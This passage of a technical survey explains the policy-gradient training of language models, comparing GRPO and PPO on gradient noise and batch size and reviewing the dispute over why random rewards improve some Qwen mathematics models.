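Rahn and colleagues also tried to steer policies away from the fragile regions. Before accepting a TD3 update, their program sampled possible next updates and checked how bad the worst outcomes were. It rejected the update if those outcomes had become noticeably worse. Within 40 gradient steps, this reduced the risk of sudden failure more than ordinary TD3 training did, but every update required many extra simulations.

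## Reinforcement learning of language models: batch size, critics and gradient direction

Policy gradient methods train language models as well as simulated robots. The model is the policy, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and a whole answer is an episode. In mathematics and programming, the model often receives only one reward, at the end of the answer, which is 1 if a checking program accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't.

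PPO needs a critic for this, typically one about as large as the model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compares answers with one another instead:

1. Sample a group of G answers to the same prompt.
2. Give each answer a reward.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
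4. Multiply the log-probability gradient of every token by the advantage of its answer, and average over tokens, answers and prompts.

If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so when an answer reaches the correct result despite a mistake along the way, training makes that mistake more likely too.

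Wei and colleagues show that subtracting the mean reward of a group of G responses keeps the average estimate in the direction of the true gradient but multiplies its length by 1 − 1/G. Dividing by the standard deviation can change the direction, because it gives some prompts more weight than others. According to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a prompt that the model solves with probability p gets a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is about 10 at p = 0.01 and 2 at p = 0.5. With this division, GRPO follows the gradient of a somewhat different objective from the expected reward. Some versions of GRPO leave it out.

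### One reward for thousands of tokens

Let sₜ be the log-probability gradient of token t and r the reward. For an answer of H tokens, the simplest estimate is

ĝ = r (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_H)

Given the text so far, each sₜ averages zero, for the same reason that a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. The inner product of any two different terms therefore also averages zero, and the squared length of the sum averages to the sum of the terms' squared lengths. If each of these is at most C on average, the total is at most CH. A reward between 0 and 1 cannot make the vector longer, so |ĝ|² averages at most CH. Subtracting |g|² gives the variance, and dividing by |g|² gives the noise scale:

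N ≤ CH/|g|² − 1

So the noise scale grows at most in proportion to length, provided the reward stays between 0 and 1 however long the answer is, C doesn't grow with length, and |g| stays above some fixed minimum. If rewards of a fixed size were added at every step instead, the variance bound would grow as H³.

This is only an upper limit, and it does not cover GRPO's group mean or a critic's predictions. Wei and colleagues measured the variance of the simple estimate on simulated control tasks and found it was about 2% of CH on HalfCheetah and 36–55% on Pendulum.

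The sum of token gradients behaves like a random walk, and the final reward multiplies the whole sum. In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that some tokens add much more to this sum than others. By their approximation, a choice between two equally likely tokens adds about 25 times as much squared length, on average, as a choice in which one token has a probability of 99%. A long answer made up mostly of near-certain tokens can therefore have a less noisy gradient than a short answer with many uncertain ones.

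One method computes a separate baseline for each position in the text, giving more weight to answers in which the model has made more uncertain choices up to that point. With groups of 4 answers, training performed as well as with groups of 32 and used over 65% fewer tokens. In runs with ordinary baselines, an 8-billion-parameter model often learned well for hundreds of steps before its gradients suddenly grew and its scores collapsed.

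Many actions may also have no effect on the result. A coding agent, for example, may spend most of its turns opening files and running tests in ways that hardly change its chance of success. These turns add nothing to the gradient on average, but GRPO still multiplies their token gradients by the advantage of the whole attempt, which adds noise. A perfect critic would avoid this noise by giving them an advantage of zero.

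Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, calculate that such a critic improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor proportional to 1/√ρ, where ρ is the fraction of turns that matter. If 4 turns in 100 matter, the factor is about 5, ignoring constants, and the noise scale becomes 25 times smaller. The rule explained 99.9% of the variation in an artificial environment where they could set ρ exactly. Real agents should gain less, because a critic's errors add back some of the noise, and a model that is nearly certain about its routine actions adds little noise to begin with.

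### How a critic changes the gradient's direction

Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They varied the batch size and how heavily PPO relied on its critic's predictions instead of the final reward.

They measured gradient directions in two control tasks, HalfCheetah and Pendulum (swinging up a pole), with a single reward after 5, 25 or 200 actions. For fixed policies, they used batches of 65,536 attempts to estimate the noise scale N and c, the cosine between the average gradient estimate and the true gradient. With these values, the formula c/√(1 + N/B) predicted the cosines at smaller batch sizes B with a median error of 0.003 on HalfCheetah and 0.015 on Pendulum.

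These were the noise scales for GRPO without the division by the standard deviation:

| Actions per attempt | Pendulum | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 144 |
| 25 | 447 | 1,949 |
| 200 | 533 | 4,032 |

This version of GRPO has c = 1. On HalfCheetah with 200 actions, a batch of 1,024 attempts therefore has an expected cosine of 1/√(1 + 4,032/1,024), or 0.45. With 16 attempts, the expected cosine is 0.06. The steps in these experiments had a fixed length, so a step with 16 attempts should make about 14% as much progress as a step with 1,024, using 1/64 of the data.

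On HalfCheetah, PPO's c was lower than GRPO's at every checkpoint from update 500 onwards, and its noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. Setting the two expected cosines equal gives the batch size at which GRPO's gradient becomes the better one:

(c_P² N_G − c_G² N_P) / (c_G² − c_P²)

where P stands for PPO and G for GRPO. Suppose GRPO has c = 1 and N = 4,032. A critic that lowers these to 0.7 and 500 gives PPO the better gradient up to about 2,900 attempts per batch. A critic with less influence, which lowers them to 0.95 and 1,500, keeps PPO ahead up to about 22,000.

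### Where GRPO catches up with PPO

The training runs mostly followed this pattern. The language models were a 3-billion-parameter model answering mathematics questions and a 4-billion-parameter agent working in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns. The table shows the batch size from which GRPO led PPO, or at least tied with it, at every larger size tested:

| Task | PPO relying heavily on critic | Moderately | Lightly |
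|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO leads from 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Tie at 16,384 | PPO still leads |
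| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Tie from 256 | PPO still leads | PPO still leads |
| Mathematics | GRPO leads from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
| Terminal agent | – | Tie at 2,048 | Tie at 2,048 |

For the terminal agent, PPO outscored GRPO by up to 5.9 percentage points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, but each setting had only one training run. PPO with a batch size of 128 matched GRPO with a batch size of 512 in about a quarter of the computing time. At a batch size of 2,048, their scores were within 0.6 points of each other, and GRPO took 18–29% less computing time because it had no critic to train.

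Wei and colleagues tested the gradient-direction explanation only in the control tasks, where every update used fresh data and moved along the estimate. Their language-model runs used AdamW, whose steps do not point along the estimate, and some of the data came from versions of the agent up to four updates old. They measured some cosines for the mathematics model, but only to check their choice of group size. The language-model results fit this explanation but do not show that gradient direction caused them.

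Even in the noisiest runs, with four answers per update (two for each of two problems), GRPO raised the mathematics model's average test score from 20.0% to 40.3%. With 4,096 answers per update, the score reached 48.1%. Both settings allowed 800 updates, so the small batches achieved about 72% of the improvement with roughly a thousandth of the data. Part of the early improvement may come from the model learning to present answers in the required format.

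### Prompts that disagree and prompts without a signal

A batch contains two kinds of randomness, in which prompts it includes and in which answers the model gives to them. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, separate the two for a version of GRPO that compares each answer with the mean of the others. With P prompts and G answers to each, the mean squared error of the gradient is

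V₁/P + V₂/(PG) + V₃/(PG(G − 1))

V₁ measures how much the exact gradient varies between prompts, V₂ the noise from sampling answers when the baseline is the prompt's true expected reward, and V₃ the extra noise from estimating that baseline from a few answers. For a fixed total number of answers, the best group size is 1 + √(V₃/V₁). If V₃ is 49 times V₁, for example, groups of 8 are best. Larger groups would make the baseline more accurate but leave too few prompts.

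*GUPO* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate gradient for each prompt in a batch and compared the gradients in pairs. Of 563 pairs, 262 (46.5%) had a negative cosine similarity, which the paper calls a conflict. Pure noise would give a negative cosine in half of all pairs, and noise with a weak shared signal would give slightly fewer, so the figure does not show that the prompts require opposite changes to the model.

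Batches with more conflicts tended to improve the model less. This result also doesn't show whether the conflicts arise by chance or from real differences between prompts, because gradients cancel in both cases. Sampling new answers to the same prompts would help to distinguish these causes, since only conflicts due to the prompts would persist. *SALT* (2026) reports that gradients from different sampled answers also cancel in several model families.

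Other prompts contribute almost nothing to the gradient. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) shows that the length of a prompt's gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of its rewards, if the gradient isn't divided by that standard deviation. For pass-or-fail rewards, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. It is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time and 0.1 when it succeeds 1% of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation restores the length for groups with mixed results, but does nothing for a group in which every answer gets the same reward. With 16 answers per group and a success rate of 1%, all the answers get the same reward in 85% of groups.

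The training objective often includes terms besides the reward, which keep the model close to its original version or keep its answers varied. Wang and colleagues sorted prompts by reward variance and found that the gradient from the reward grew with the variance, while the gradient from the other terms stayed the same. The other terms could therefore dominate on low-variance prompts, and the agents drifted towards stock reasoning that looked varied but depended little on the prompt. Training only on the prompts with the highest reward variance improved performance in planning, mathematics, web navigation and programming. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) similarly found that leaving out prompts whose answers all received the same reward raised the score at which training levelled off.

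Sampling more answers per prompt reduces noise and makes groups with both right and wrong answers more common, and it can also improve the objective. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* introduces MaxRL, which averages the gradients of only the successful answers. For a prompt with success rate p, the average estimate approaches the gradient of log p as the number of answers grows, which gives the prompt a weight of 1/p. The signal-to-noise ratio improved with more answers, despite the large weight on hard prompts. On randomly generated mazes, MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze did better than a standard method with 128, so the choice of objective mattered more there than reducing noise by averaging.

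### How large a batch is useful

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO on competition mathematics. They sampled 8 answers per prompt, used each batch for one update, and raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. The table shows what each setting needed to reach a score of about 77% on the same hardware:

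| Prompts per batch | Updates | Answers used | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 200 | 102,400 | 13.6 |
| 128 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 256 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.5 |
| 1,024 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 4,096 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 |
| 256, with the learning rate for 128 | 100 | 204,800 | 16.9 |

As the batch size grew from 128 to 1,024 prompts, training needed proportionally fewer updates and no more data. Larger batches also saved time, because a processor can generate many answers together more efficiently than a few. Doubling the batch without raising the learning rate wasted much of the data.

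The way a gradient estimate's length changes with batch size shows how noisy the estimate is. If it is nearly all noise, its length falls in proportion to the batch size raised to the power −0.5. Li and colleagues measured an exponent of −0.468 from 64 to 1,024 prompts. When the batch doubled from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts, the length fell to 0.823 of its previous value, whereas pure noise would have reduced it to 0.707.

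The two-batch method described earlier turns that last figure into a noise scale of about 3,700 prompts, or 30,000 answers. The cosine for an unbiased estimate would then be about 0.13 with 64 prompts and 0.46 with 1,024. This calculation is rough because it uses median lengths from separate training runs. But the same noise scale also implies an exponent of −0.46 for the smaller batches, close to the measured one. With this noise scale, the trade-off curve of McCandlish and colleagues would predict that training needs 1.2 times as many answers with 1,024 prompts as with 128, 1.5 times as many with 2,048 and 2.0 times as many with 4,096. The measured ratios were 1.0, 1.6 and 1.6, but these are approximate because Li and colleagues checked the score only at intervals.

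With PPO on another model, learning per answer stayed about the same for batches of 256 to 2,048 answers and changed at 4,096. Much as before, the policy's gradient shrank with larger batches, but the critic's hardly shrank, so the two networks may have different critical batch sizes.

These comparisons concern reaching a fixed score, and the best batch size can differ for a longer run. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, small batches improved faster at first, but larger ones levelled off at a higher score. This resembles the convex case with a constant learning rate, where noise sets the level at which progress stops. However, a noise floor alone would not explain why the small-batch runs also stagnated on separate benchmarks while their scores on problems like those in training were still rising.

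*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study the related question of how to divide a fixed total number of answers between prompts per batch, answers per prompt and updates. The best number of answers per prompt rose with the total and then levelled off. In one set of runs with 32 prompts per batch, 2,048 answers per prompt were no better than 512. On easy problems, more answers per prompt mainly made the model more reliable at what it could already solve, while on hard problems they helped it find rare solutions. More answers can therefore improve the training data as well as the accuracy of the gradient.

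### What pretraining contributes

A model that chose tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a particular five-token answer about once in 3 × 10²³ attempts, so every group would fail and every advantage would be zero. Pretraining makes correct answers common enough to appear in groups of 8 or 16.

Researchers choose problems that the model solves some of the time. Cheng and colleagues' easy set contained problems that a reference model solved 30–60% of the time, and Li and colleagues removed problems that their model always or never solved. The noise scales above therefore apply to favourable conditions.

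In an image-classification experiment in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, the classifier received a reward of 1 for naming the right class and 0 otherwise. When its initial success rate was low, REINFORCE made no meaningful progress, even with very many guesses per image. Supervised training on the same task worked, as did MaxRL with enough guesses. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) propose in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that the gain from reinforcement learning depends on both the strength of the gradient signal and how much additional reward is within reach. On this view, reinforcement learning helps less if it starts too early, when the model rarely succeeds, or too late, when there is little left to improve.

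Pretraining may also reduce how far the weights have to move. A forum overview, *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, reports that reinforcement learning leaves about 80% of a model's weights unchanged, compared with about 20% for supervised fine-tuning. Rounding of 16-bit weights may explain part of this. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) cites evidence that supervised fine-tuning can succeed when it trains only a random 0.001% of a model's weights, and investigates whether random subsets also suffice for reinforcement learning. If a task needs only small changes, and many different sets of weights can provide them, a noisy gradient can produce a useful change in many ways. As with evolution strategies, movement in other directions does little harm where the reward hardly curves.

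*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found that weights and outputs moved along nearly straight lines during training, across many models and settings. By the hundred-step argument, we would expect this if successive updates share a weak but steady direction while their noise cancels. But the shared direction may not be the gradient of the reward, because a constant bias would also produce a straight path, and some models improve even when their rewards are random.

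## Random rewards: improvement without a gradient signal

Suppose that a program ignores what a language model writes and gives each answer a reward of 1 with probability γ and 0 otherwise. Every policy then has the same expected reward, γ, so the policy gradient is exactly zero:

∇J = Σ π(y) γ ∇log π(y) = γ ∇ Σ π(y) = 0

The sums run over all possible answers y, whose probabilities always add up to 1. The noise scale is infinite because its denominator is the squared length of a zero gradient. Averaging over more answers only shrinks the estimates toward zero, since there is no underlying direction to find. If the model still gets better at mathematics, the cause cannot be a weak gradient signal that adds up over many steps.

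### Gains on Qwen models

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported such an improvement. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For each batch, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 64 problems, and the program took eight gradient steps on them. The researchers repeated the training with five kinds of reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The table shows the gains in percentage points, including those on AIME 2024, a harder competition:

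| What earned a reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 | – |
| The model's most common answer, on problems where it was wrong | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Chance (γ = 0.5) | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 | 10.3 |

Other values of γ, from 0.001 to 0.7, eventually produced gains of 15–20 points on MATH-500. At γ = 0.001, only about one of the 64 groups in a batch contains any reward.

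OLMo2 and Llama 3 models stayed roughly level or got worse with random rewards. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with the other rewards, but not with random ones.

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this change alone would have raised the score to about 59.5%, accounting for nearly half of the observed gain. Making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the score to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered the scores of the Llama and OLMo2 models.

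### How clipping can favour likely tokens

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to the clipping that GRPO takes from PPO. Clipping removes the gradients that would push the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one further outside the limits of 0.8 and 1.2, but keeps those that would bring it back. With random rewards, positive and negative advantages are equally strong on average, so their gradients cancel when the ratio is between the limits, but outside them only the gradients that bring the ratio back remain.

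On the first of the eight steps, every ratio is 1 and the average update is zero. On later steps, noise moves some ratios outside the limits, and the average update moves them back.

This pull is uneven because a probability cannot exceed 1. If a token starts at 0.85, clipping pushes it up when it falls below 0.68 but never pushes it down, because its probability would have to exceed 1.02. If a token starts at 0.02, clipping pushes it up when it falls below 0.016 and down when it rises above 0.024. Likely tokens therefore tend to gain probability at the expense of unlikely ones, whatever the rewards.

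Whether this helps depends on which habit it strengthens. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2 also wrote code in 98% of its answers, but it got only 21% of those right, compared with 40% of its answers without code.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation cannot cause this bias, because the advantages in a group still add up to zero and, with random rewards, do not depend on what the answers contain.

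### What happens without clipping

Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways. They deleted it from the program, enlarged the minibatch so that each batch of answers gave only one gradient step, or collected fewer answers to get the same single step. With clipping, the model wrote more code and gained about 21 points. Without clipping, it did not reliably improve over 650 steps.

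Repeated runs made the result less clear. The two versions that took one step per batch were stable, but they made only an eighth as many updates, which could itself explain why they changed little. The version without clipping kept all the updates, and its results varied enormously between random seeds. Some runs reached high scores, but there was no meaningful gain on average.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues replied in 2025 by using random rewards as a test. With random rewards, an algorithm that follows the policy gradient should leave the average score unchanged. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two such algorithms, RLoo (REINFORCE with the mean reward of the other answers as a baseline) and REBEL, which approximates natural policy gradient. Both raised the model's score with correct rewards and left it flat with random ones. PPO and GRPO changed the score considerably with random rewards,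 and GRPO raised it with one random seed but lowered it with another.

In a bandit with two equally good actions, GRPO favoured the action that was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE did not. This supports the clipping explanation in a setting where a model's mathematical knowledge plays no part. However, strengthening likely behaviour does not reliably improve answers, as the score fell in one language-model run.

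In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute that clipping causes the gains. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is typically at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it.

The clipping correction could still matter despite its smaller size, because the unclipped part averages zero and its effects largely cancel over many updates, as in the hundred-step argument. A push in a constant direction would have as large a total effect as random pushes 17 times its size after about 300 updates, but the calculation does not show how consistent the correction is. The gains without clipping are better evidence against the explanation, although the repeated runs by Shao and colleagues suggest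 that some such gains happen by chance.

Chen and colleagues also found that, with random rewards, entropy (a measure of how varied the model's answers are) fell with clipping and rose without it, yet accuracy could improve in both cases. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead presents falling entropy as the consistent driver of training with random rewards across many model families.

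Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If c of G answers are correct, random rewards lower the correct answers' total advantage by an expected c(G − c)/G compared with correct rewards, before any division by the standard deviation. In a group of 16, that is 4 with 8 correct answers and 1.75 with 14. But c(G − c)/G is all the advantage that correct rewards would have given them, so random rewards give correct answers an average advantage of zero, however strong the model is. The formula helps explain why stronger models fluctuate less, but it doesn't explain why they would improve.

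### Memorised problems and weak baselines

Some of the gains may come from test problems that the model saw during pretraining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama 3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures dropped to 0% and 2%.

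Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated calculations with 5 or 10 steps, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random and other uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

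Chen and colleagues reply that a distilled Llama model also improved with random rewards, while a smaller and possibly contaminated Qwen-Math model did not improve as much. The first result is weak evidence against contamination, because they also report signs that both the Llama model's base and its teacher had seen MATH-500. The second suggests that contamination alone is not enough to produce the same improvement.

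The starting score of 49.4% was also unusually low. When Shao and colleagues tried other prompts without any training, a passage of Latin filler text raised the score to 68.8%, close to the 70.8% reached by training with random rewards. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much better without the standard chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to the level it reached without the template.

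Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, it should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples. A fair comparison would also test the trained models with the better prompts, since their scores might rise too.

### Gains on synthetic problems

Memorised test answers cannot explain every gain from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic arithmetic problems to test checkpoints from OLMo-2's training. For checkpoints from early in pretraining, even correct rewards barely helped. For later ones, correct rewards worked but random rewards remained weak. Once training had moved to a mixture with more high-quality and task-focused text, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy.

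In one experiment, they compared a checkpoint from the end of pretraining with another from 5 billion tokens later. Both trained on identical stored answers with identical random rewards, in 16 runs of 500 updates each:

| Wrote the answers | Trained on them | Accuracy before | Average gain, in points | Final accuracy of the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
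| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The best runs can be misleading because selecting them by test score uses the correct answers. The run that reached 80% gained 66.5 points, while the other 15 runs in that row gained only about 0.4 points on average. Improvement was much more widespread in the last row, where the runs other than the best gained about 12 points on average.

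Random movement could produce some of this average gain. A model with 13.5% accuracy can lose at most 13.5 points but gain many more, so random changes to its parameters can raise the average accuracy across runs if much better parameters lie nearby. The earlier checkpoint may have had few such parameters within reach.

The prompt also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. In the best of 32 runs, the score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

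*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) also found that the effect of random rewards depends on the prompts. Training on a narrow set of mathematics prompts could improve a model that was already good at them, while training on a broad set made the model's output more random and reduced its abilities. The paper suggests that random rewards reinforce the answers a model gives most often. But those answers also go unrewarded most often, and the two effects cancel on average, so this explanation needs another source of bias, such as clipping.

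*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute over clipping, contamination and model strength, and describes it as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

### Checking whether training follows the gradient

A rising score does not by itself show that training followed a weak gradient signal. This matters more for pretrained language models than for simulated robots, whose randomly initialised networks have no walking behaviour to strengthen. Small steps along the gradient could explain the mathematics gains that Wei and colleagues obtained with four answers per update, but so could a better answer format or the strengthening of existing behaviour. Three checks would help distinguish these explanations.

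1. **Train with random rewards.** Keep everything else the same and average over several random seeds. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such controls. On MATH-500, random rewards gave 21.4 of the 29.1 points, leaving 7.7 for the correct rewards to explain. Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, argues that a second control should reward the model's most common answer, since becoming more consistent can also raise a score. That control gave 27.1 points, which leaves only 2.0. Gao's evidence comes mainly from a simple simulation, and subtracting scores is only a rough guide. With correct rewards, for example, the model's use of code first rose and later fell, so its improvement partly had a different cause.

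2. **Measure the cosine with a large-sample gradient.** Freeze the model, estimate the gradient of the correct reward from a very large sample without clipping, and compare the actual updates with it. Comparing updates only with one another would miss a clipping bias that they share. A cosine reliably above zero shows that the updates point towards higher reward. Measuring it for random-reward updates too would show how much of that agreement comes from the algorithm's bias.

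3. **Test on new problems.** These should be problems that the model cannot have seen, such as ones written after its training data ended. On AIME 2025, which meets this condition for the models that Shao and colleagues tested, correct rewards had a clear advantage. The other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. With only 30 questions, differences of less than about 2 points may be due to chance, so a larger set of new problems would be a better test.
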